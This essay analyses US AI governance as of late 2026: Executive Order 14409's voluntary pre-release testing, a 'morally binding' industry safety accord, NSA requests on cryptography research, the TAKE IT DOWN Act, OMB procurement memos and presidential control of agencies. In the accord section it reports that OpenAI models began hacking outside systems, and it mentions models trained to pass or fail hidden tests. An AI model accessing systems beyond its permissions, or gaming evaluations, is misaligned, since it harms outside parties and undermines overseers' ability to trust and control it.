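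More than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider reading hundreds of their documents could not tell, for about half of the promises, whether the companies had kept them. The White House had not set up a way to check. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be more specific and suited to each company's business, and that signers publish a progress report, perhaps after six months.

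### The order Trump almost signed in May

In 2026 the Trump administration wanted access to the models themselves before release. That spring, the newsletter Superintelligence reported that the White House was drafting an executive order on vetting AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that officials planned a signing for May 21 and invited top AI executives to the Oval Office.

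Trump called it off hours beforehand because he was concerned that the policy could dull America's technological edge, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2026). Politico published a leaked draft the next day. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributed the delay to objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI adviser. This account is secondhand, but it fits what happened to the text.

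On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that it was nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. Trump cut the period of early government access from 90 days to 30, when some in industry wanted 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials involved.

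The length of the voluntary access period drew lobbying, even though a company may decline 90 days as freely as 30. Executives probably expected that refusing would be awkward once the president had named a period. Three months is also a long time to hold back a finished model while competitors release theirs.

### Thirty days of access and no veto

In the order, Trump gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework with developers. A developer first asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The NSA decides this from the classified tests of hacking abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is mediocre at hacking would apparently not be covered.

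If the model is covered, the developer may let the government use it for up to 30 days, under rules to protect trade secrets and keep the model from leaking. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model before the public does. This early access is meant to let banks and power companies find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have the same tool.

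In the White House text, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often say they come before its public release. The government could therefore have a model for considerably longer than a month before the public gets it, depending on how long the partners have it first.

The developer decides when to release the model, whatever the testers find. Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and he cited no statute that could have supported one. If the NSA finds on day 20 that a model can break into hospital networks, it can warn the developer and ask for a delay, but officials would need authority under some other law to stop the release.

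Trump's disclaimer, however, limits only how officials may read one section of the order. He did not promise that the government would never require licenses, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority.

When Trump signed the order, the White House boasted in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that he had eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". According to PPC Land, the two presidents' approaches follow the same logic. Both aim to see powerful models early, but Biden compelled companies to hand over information, while Trump asks them for the model itself. If companies agree, Trump's testers can learn more than Biden's could have from a written report.

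### A framework few people have read

Officials finished the framework roughly on time. The White House reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The White House did not publish the text. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers objected and that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

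On September 9, a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump that the framework "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They have a good case. Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, since a developer that knew them could train a model to pass or fail them, but less sense for the rules on who may become a trusted partner and how the government protects the models it borrows.

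The secrecy would also make the framework harder to enforce if the government ever tried to treat it as compulsory. Under federal law, an agency generally cannot penalize someone for ignoring a rule that it should have published and didn't, unless that person actually knew the rule. Small labs could raise this defense because, unlike the large labs, they have not seen the framework.

CAISI's testing agreements are separate from the framework. CAISI's predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. By the time the White House was drafting its order, CAISI had announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, Superintelligence reported. On the same day, Microsoft signed a parallel but deliberately broader agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute.

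These agreements do not depend on Order 14409. They let CAISI test models but do not give it the power to license them. Trump did not name CAISI in the order's section on frontier models. He gave the main jobs to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and told them to consult Commerce through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent institute. A developer may therefore have to deal with two sets of federal testers, neither of which can block the release of its model.

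### The renaming order and the accord of September 29

On September 29, 2026, Trump released both an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the companies' accord. According to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, the order has legal force but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence" only in official federal documents and communications.

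Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Agencies will still have to apply the definition of "artificial intelligence" that Congress enacted in 2020 and that other federal laws refer to.

The accord concerns safety but has no legal force. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Trump signed it along with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and xAI's Elon Musk. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) carries a wire story that quotes or paraphrases most of the page. Each company is to have four layers of "controls and audits":

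- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the fixes

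The first layer includes making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The table compares this accord with the promises to Biden.

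| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 15 companies, then Apple | Six companies and the president |
| Models | Mostly those more powerful than existing ones | Frontier models the company trains or deploys |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside testers look for dangers in the model | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls |
| Role for the board | None | A committee oversees the work |
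| Public reports | Promised | Not among the four layers |
| Sharing information with government | Promised | Not among the four layers |
| Intended to last | Until regulations cover the same issues | Whether or not the law requires it |

Amazon and Microsoft made the earlier promises but did not sign the accord, while xAI signed only the accord. Two signers that now promise outside audits, Nvidia and Meta, are among the companies that scored zero for protecting model weights.

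Nobody can sue a company for failing to take these steps, although some news reports said that the accord "mandates" them. The accord is not a contract, because the government promised nothing in return, and Trump strongly implied that it was not legally binding when he called it "morally binding." Although he signed it, it is not a presidential directive either, because the reported text does not instruct any agency to do anything.

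The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. Competitors can usually agree legally on how to test a product, but an agreement to slow its development would be much riskier under that law.

The deception theory might work better for the 2026 promises than it did for the 2023 ones, because whether a company has hired an outside auditor is a plain fact, unlike whether it is "advancing privacy". If a developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could prove the lie fairly easily. A real audit could still be weak, since the company chooses its auditor and can ask easy questions.

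Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, is more favorable. Londono calls the accord in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, though he too sees unanswered questions.

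His view has some merit, because large companies already use auditors and board committees to manage financial risk, and six competitors adopted the idea without waiting for Congress. But the law requires financial audits of public companies, sets standards for the auditors, and makes the companies publish the results. The accord uses the same structure without those rules. Public companies usually publish their board committees' charters, so outsiders may be able to see whether Google's board has set up a committee, but they may not learn what the auditor tells the committee.

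The signers disagree about what comes next. They wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and Amodei used the same words with reporters. Sacks, by contrast, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

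### The NSA's request to pause research

The government also makes requests that it does not announce. On December 3, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communications secret, and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the request was already weeks old, and neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it.

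Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026; reproduced on LessWrong by interstice, 2026) traced the matter to private conversations over the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The labs had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The administration asked the labs to pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

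Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on December 5, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the government first, restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, but they moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

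The companies may therefore have accepted the purpose of the request but not all of its terms. Keeping a discovery secret protects people who still use the old encryption. Stopping the research has a less certain benefit, because others may find the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the work that month, saying nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs. A short pause could still be worthwhile if it gave banks and governments time to change their systems.

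VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and he compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". Under Order 14409, the agency decides only whether a model is covered. If it has told companies not to release models and they have obeyed, it has privately gained the veto that Trump said his order did not authorize. A developer can refuse such a request, but outsiders cannot judge whether the request was reasonable because they don't know it exists.

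The NSA has relied on voluntary restraint before. In 1981, after a dispute over academic cryptography, a group of researchers, convened at the agency's urging, recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for review before publication, and many did for a while.

On December 7, *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the NSA was considering such limits. The agency would have trouble finding a law that lets it impose them. Export controls can restrict what a lab shares with foreigners, and the government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but neither power lets the NSA forbid American researchers to do the mathematics.

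## What Congress has put into statute

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model, report its dangers to the government or get permission to release it. Biden therefore turned to the Defense Production Act of 1950, and Trump has relied on promises and private requests. The AI laws Congress has passed instead deal mainly with research, the government's own use of AI, competition with China and nonconsensual intimate images.

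The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates federal research and defines AI for legal purposes. It also directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The annual defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to keep the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models off its systems, sets up a committee to study much more capable future AI, and lets the Treasury restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. The investment rules bind private firms but don't address model safety.

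Lawmakers often attach AI provisions to the defense act because Congress passes one every year, but the next one has met opposition in both chambers. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could still compare the House bill only with a Senate committee draft.

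Separate AI safety bills did no better before the November election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

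The proposals have since become much stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring developers to get approval before each release. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although one sponsor, Representative Trahan, had offered in June to preempt state laws for three years. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but no federal safety statute supports that deadline.

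### The TAKE IT DOWN Act: what is a crime

Congress has acted most strongly against people who publish sexual images of others without their consent. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and Trump signed it on May 19.

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images online, including a "digital forgery", which is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with AI or other software. A forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so an obvious cartoon is outside the law. If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

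- the person did not consent to its publication
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- it is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three for images of children. In cases involving children, prosecutors must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime. Agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

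The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not punish people who make a fake without publishing it, and it puts no duty on the developer whose model produced it. Minnesota's ban, which xAI is challenging in court, targets the tools. Congress's narrower approach leaves much of the problem unaddressed but may be safer under the First Amendment. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that people have a right to keep AI-generated images of child sexual abuse at home if no real child appears in them (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). That ruling does not directly threaten the Act, which covers only published images of identifiable people.

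The Act's first conviction was for an extreme case. James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. He harassed former girlfriends with real and fake sexual images and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Police first charged him in January 2025, before the Act became law, but he continued the harassment after his release, and women were still reporting him that June.

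In September 2026 a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years. The new law's maximum terms are too short to account for most of that sentence, but he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which were already federal crimes. The Act probably matters more in cases where the fake image is the only offense, especially in states like Ohio, which Cole says has no law specifically on deepfakes.

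### What platforms must do within 48 hours

The Act also gave platforms one year, until May 19, 2026, to set up a way for people to have such images removed. This requirement covers public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and those that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images as a business. Email providers, broadband providers, and most sites that choose their own content, such as streaming services, are exempt.

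To have an image of herself removed, a person must send the platform a signed request that says where the image is, states in good faith that she did not consent, and gives her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of.

Free speech groups worry that people will misuse this process. A platform may have to pay a penalty if it leaves an unlawful picture up, but it is immune from lawsuits if it removes a lawful one in good faith. With two days to decide and perhaps thousands of requests, many platforms will delete pictures before checking them. Congress gave users no right to object when their posts are removed and set no special penalty for false requests. Trump added to this worry in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the bill for himself too because, he said, nobody was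 treated worse online. But a request about ordinary criticism or satire would not be valid, because the duty to remove covers only intimate images.

Lawyers can even dispute whether the removal duty covers deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal provisions list "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal provisions mention only the depictions. Courts usually assume that Congress means different things by different terms, so a platform could argue that it has to remove only real images. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and the headings of the crimes call the other kind "authentic", a word that would be unnecessary if every depiction were real. The reading that includes deepfakes is more convincing, and the FTC shares it, though after *Loper Bright*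 a judge would not have to defer to the commission.

Congress also left open how the duty fits with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from many claims over what their users post. A platform that ignored a request would probably cite that law as a defense, though it would be odd for Congress to create a duty that its own earlier statute canceled.

### The FTC's part

The FTC enforces the removal duty. A failure to reasonably comply counts as a violation of an FTC rule, so the commission can seek a fine for the first offense, which it usually cannot do when a company breaks a voluntary promise. FTC (2026) gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a site that ignored a hundred of them could owe more than $5 million. The commission can also pursue nonprofits for breaching this duty, although it usually has no authority over them.

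In May 2026 the FTC opened a complaint website and reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency then warned 12 "nudify" websites, which make fake nudes, and accused them of offering no way to request removal.

The FTC wrote in its template for these warnings that the letter "does not reflect a formal determination" of a violation, so under the *Bennett* test a site probably could not sue over it. If the FTC sues a site, the site might argue that it is not a covered platform. A service that returns each picture only to the customer who ordered it does not much resemble a forum for users' content, and it may not be publishing anything either. The Act does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court might not count sending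 an image to one other person as publishing it.

In late September, the FTC was still asking the public for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No lawsuit or fine against a platform under the Act appears to have become public, so the removal duty seems not to have been tested in court yet. That isn't surprising after a few months, and the threat of fines alone may lead a large platform to comply.

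### The government's own use of AI

Congress has also passed two laws on how agencies buy and use AI, though it left most of the details to OMB. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to send agencies a memorandum on the subject and to update it every two years for a decade. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required OMB to make sure that AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and government data, and required agencies to keep inventories of the AI they use.

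The first memorandum was due in September 2021. OMB issued it, as M-24-10, in March 2024, two and a half years late but just in time for the deadline in Biden's AI order. The order apparently prompted OMB to act after the statute alone had failed to.

The statutes mattered more after Trump revoked that order. OMB still had a legal duty to guide agencies on AI, and on April 3, 2025, it replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21 and replaced a companion memorandum on buying AI with M-25-22. Nothing replaced the reporting duty for developers, which no statute required. The statutes may not explain this difference, because the new administration wanted agencies to use more AI and might have written guidance for them anyway.

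The safeguards in the two memoranda differ less than the politics might suggest. Both list uses of AI that could seriously affect people, such as deciding who gets benefits, and set minimum practices for them. An agency that cannot follow these practices generally has to stop using the system or get a written waiver from its chief AI officer. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10's separate categories for AI that affects safety and AI that affects rights with a single category, "high-impact" AI.

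| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required, under realistic conditions | Required, under realistic conditions |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce them | No separate duty, but agencies must assess effects on civil rights |
| People harmed by a decision | Human review and appeal, and often a chance to opt out of the AI beforehand | Human review and appeal, but no general right to opt out |

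The loss of the discrimination checks is the most serious of these changes, since a hiring or benefits system can work well on average and still fail one group badly. It is also the change most open to criticism under the 2020 Act, in which Congress told OMB to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. OMB could answer that assessing civil rights meets this requirement. The Act lists topics the memorandum must cover but doesn't set a level of protection, so each administration can write quite a different one.

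### How the order on "woke AI" reached vendors

In July 2025, Trump used the government's buying power to influence how AI models respond. In Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", he told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. A model must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral. He named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" a model should not favor.

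Trump gave OMB 120 days to tell agencies how to carry out the order, and OMB did so in M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures. They must put the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones, and the principles bind a vendor once it signs.

Under M-26-04, a vendor must at least give the agency its acceptable use policy, basic documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own tests for bias, but OMB told them not to demand sensitive technical details such as model weights. A vendor may satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing its instructions to the model, since the order is aimed mainly at ideological judgments that users cannot see.

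The contract terms make this enforceable. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. OMB also told agencies to make compliance material to payment, so a contractor that knowingly bills the government while violating a material term can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, a law against fraud.

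It is hard to say how often anyone could win such a case, because two honest reviewers may well disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral, and a vendor that made a reasonable judgment has not committed fraud. A missing document is much easier to prove. The order may therefore lead to more paperwork about models rather than a change in their political slant, though a cautious vendor might adjust its model anyway to avoid an argument with a large customer.

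### The TikTok law: a statute that nobody enforced

A statute binds the president, but someone in the executive branch has to enforce it. The law Congress passed in April 2024 to force the sale of TikTok shows how much enforcement matters. It is not an AI law as such, but one of its conditions was that the new owners could not cooperate with TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, on the algorithm that chooses what users see.

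The law gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would owe up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed it through them. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well under way and that the parties had signed binding agreements.

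TikTok sued, and on January 17 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*. The Court found that the law did not violate the First Amendment, because Congress had good reason to fear that China could collect data on Americans through the app. TikTok went offline the following night and came back within a day, after Trump, then president-elect, promised in a post that companies would not be liable for helping to restore it.

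On January 20, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. Congress had allowed an extension, but he could not have met its conditions because there was no sale to certify. He renewed the instruction four times, until a joint venture led by American investors took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, a year after the deadline. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had not violated the law, and gave up any claims the government might have had against them. She argued that an abrupt shutdown would have interfered with the president's duties in national security and foreign affairs.

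Her argument is weak because Congress had considered national security when it passed the law and had decided how much extra time a president could grant. Trump was acting against Congress's express will, the situation in which Justice Jackson thought a president's power is lowest. The Constitution also requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The best defense of Trump's approach is practical. He used the delay to get a sale, as Congress wanted, and 170 million people kept an app many of them relied on.

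### Why courts rarely review a decision not to enforce

*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) would have been an obstacle for anyone who wanted a court to order enforcement. Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using certain drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved them as safe and effective for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the prisoners sued under the APA.

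The Supreme Court ruled against them. The APA does not allow review of decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion, and Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, presumed that a refusal to enforce is such a decision. An agency cannot pursue every violation, so it has to decide which cases are worth the money and which it can win, and judges are poorly placed to make those choices. Rehnquist added that an agency that does nothing is not using its power to coerce anyone, and compared its choice to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

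Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but objected to the presumption. He argued that Congress creates agencies partly because government inaction can hurt people as badly as government action. That criticism is fair where Congress passed a law to protect a particular group, but it doesn't resolve how a judge would set an agency's priorities.

Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency clear instructions on when to enforce. Rehnquist also left open whether courts could review a policy of nonenforcement so extreme that the agency has abdicated its responsibilities. The TikTok orders look closer to that than the FDA's refusal did, because Trump publicly suspended the law's main penalty for every company that would have had to pay it. Challengers could make the same argument against BIS, which announced that it would not enforce its own AI Diffusion Rule, if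 Congress had not exempted export controls from review under the APA.

Even then, a plaintiff must show an injury of its own, and the people a law protects often cannot. In 2023, in *United States v. Texas*, the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to demand more immigration arrests, partly because courts have traditionally not heard demands that the government prosecute someone else. A rival app that lost advertising to TikTok might have had a better chance of establishing standing.

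The same problem could arise under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A woman whose removal request a platform ignores has suffered an injury, but Congress did not tell the FTC which complaints it must pursue. If the commission does nothing, *Heckler* will probably prevent her from forcing it to act, and the Act does not let her sue the platform.

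## Who can enforce each instrument, and how far companies can rely on it

A private person can rarely force an agency to enforce a law, but the president can order it to. Most presidential AI policy starts as an instruction to officials, and it affects companies only if those officials carry it out. Agencies have a mixed record of carrying out these instructions.

### How well agencies follow instructions

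Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided the three documents into 45 requirements and, in October and November 2022, searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one. They confirmed about 27 percent and found that agencies had missed the deadline for another 16 percent. For the remaining 58 percent they could not tell. (The paper puts the number of confirmed requirements at 11, but its percentages imply 12.)

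Agencies did not comply noticeably better with the statute than with the orders. Congress set deadlines for four of the Act's requirements, and agencies missed all four, including those for OMB's memorandum on using AI and a new job category for AI specialists. Nobody outside the government could easily sue over the missed deadlines, because a late hiring plan rarely injures anyone in particular.

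Vague drafting caused some of the trouble. Trump had told agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, but nobody had said whether an agency without any AI had to publish an empty list. Of 220 agencies the order might have covered, 76 percent had no list. Even among the 37 largest agencies, counted together with their sub-agencies, 21 had none. The Energy Department filed the AI regulation plan that another order required, but wrote "None" in every section.

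Lawrence and colleagues blame agencies' neglect of the two orders on shortages of staff, expertise and committed leadership. The researchers could see only public documents, so agencies may have done more than they found. The president who issued both orders had also left office almost two years before the search, which may explain some of the neglect.

GAO, which could question officials, reported somewhat better results in December 2023. Of 23 large civilian agencies, 10 had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. GAO made 35 recommendations to fix the gaps, and reported that agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

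The Small Business Administration responded differently to Trump's AI orders than to a requirement set by Congress. In March 2025 it paused all its AI use to check whether it complied with the new orders, and a year later the pause still covered everything except seven trial projects. It did not publish its first list of AI uses until March 2026, more than three years after Congress made such lists a legal requirement. Its officials told GAO they could not work out why no earlier list existed.

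Something similar happened at the Pentagon, which adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks in 2022. By February 2026, the office overseeing this work had filled three of its ten positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. In four cases, officials said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). Some of the projects that do not closely follow the guidelines are weapons (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). GAO cannot compel the department to act, so it suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to adopt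 GAO's earlier recommendations.

By contrast, agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's February 2026 post, and they reported finishing more than a hundred tasks under Biden's order. Agencies seem to comply best when the president is paying attention and the task is clear. Stopping something is also usually easier than building it: an official can block a chatbot in an afternoon, but an accurate inventory takes months and staff the agency may not have. If this is right, a post can work very well for ending a relationship with a company but rather poorly for setting up a testing program.

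### How presidents control officials

A president's bluntest means of control is to fire an official, such as a Commerce Secretary who refuses to loosen chip controls. Because the secretary knows this can happen, the president can usually get compliance without firing anyone.

Presidents also control agencies through OMB, which drafts the president's budget request. After Congress appropriates money, OMB releases it to agencies in portions, though a 1974 law limits the president's power to withhold it. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important draft rules before agencies publish them and can send them back. In February 2025 Trump extended that review to most of the independent commissions' work. But review can also slow the president's own plans. A study of 22,000 regulations, cited by Lawrence and colleagues, found that vacancies and heavy workloads delayed the rules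 presidents cared about most.

For most of a century, the commissions' members had some protection from dismissal. Congress let a president remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these faults. He told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

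Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, penalizes companies and sues them under some 80 statutes. He concluded that because the Constitution gives executive power to the president, a president must be able to fire anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that the Court expressly overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

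The reasoning extends well beyond the FTC. Trump had also fired Democratic members of commissions that handle workplace discrimination and unsafe products, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Roberts left open whether the reasoning applies to the Federal Reserve. In a separate, narrower case, the Court held that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue against her dismissal, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

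The practical change is smaller than it may seem. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that presidents already chose the FTC's chair and influenced its budget, and that its priorities had shifted with every recent administration. But a commissioner could previously refuse a particular instruction, such as to drop a case against the president's ally, and keep the job. The FTC enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty and is the federal agency most likely to punish a company for breaking a safety promise. A developer's risk of FTC enforcement now depends more on whether it is on good terms with the president. The FTC must still follow its statutes, and companies can still contest its decisions in court.

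### Who can penalize a company

A president who fully controls an agency gains no power that the agency lacks. Penalties for companies come from statutes and contracts, whatever document the policy appears in.

| Instrument | Who can make officials carry it out | Who can penalize a company that ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential statement | The president | Nobody, unless an official has power under another law | Trump's December 2025 post on H200 sales |
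| Voluntary commitment | Does not apply | The FTC or a state attorney general, if the company deceived customers | The September 2026 accord |
| Executive order | The president | Nobody, unless a statute reaches the company | Order 14409, which leaves testing voluntary |
| OMB memorandum | OMB and the president | The agency that signed the contract; the Justice Department, in cases of fraud | The 2025 memorandum on "woke AI" |
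| Agency rule | The president, and sometimes the courts | The agency; prosecutors, if the statute makes violations a crime | BIS's rules on chip exports |
| Statute | The president, and sometimes the courts | Agencies and prosecutors; private parties, if Congress lets them sue | The TAKE IT DOWN Act |

### Why companies obey anyway

In April 1962 US Steel raised its prices, and President Kennedy condemned the increase at a press conference. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry, and the Pentagon began moving orders to cheaper mills. US Steel withdrew the increase within three days, although no law required it to. Truman had lost in court after seizing the steel mills ten years earlier, but Kennedy had issued no order that anyone could challenge.

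AI companies face the same kinds of pressure. Officials have wide discretion in choosing contractors. Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China because BIS could have refused to license those sales. An investigation costs a company money even if it did nothing wrong, and investors hear about it long before anyone clears the company. Public blame can do harm by itself, as when more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic after the ban. The force of a statement therefore depends on how much the company needs things the government controls. A chip exporter needs a great deal, while a small developer with no federal customers might safely ignore the same statement.

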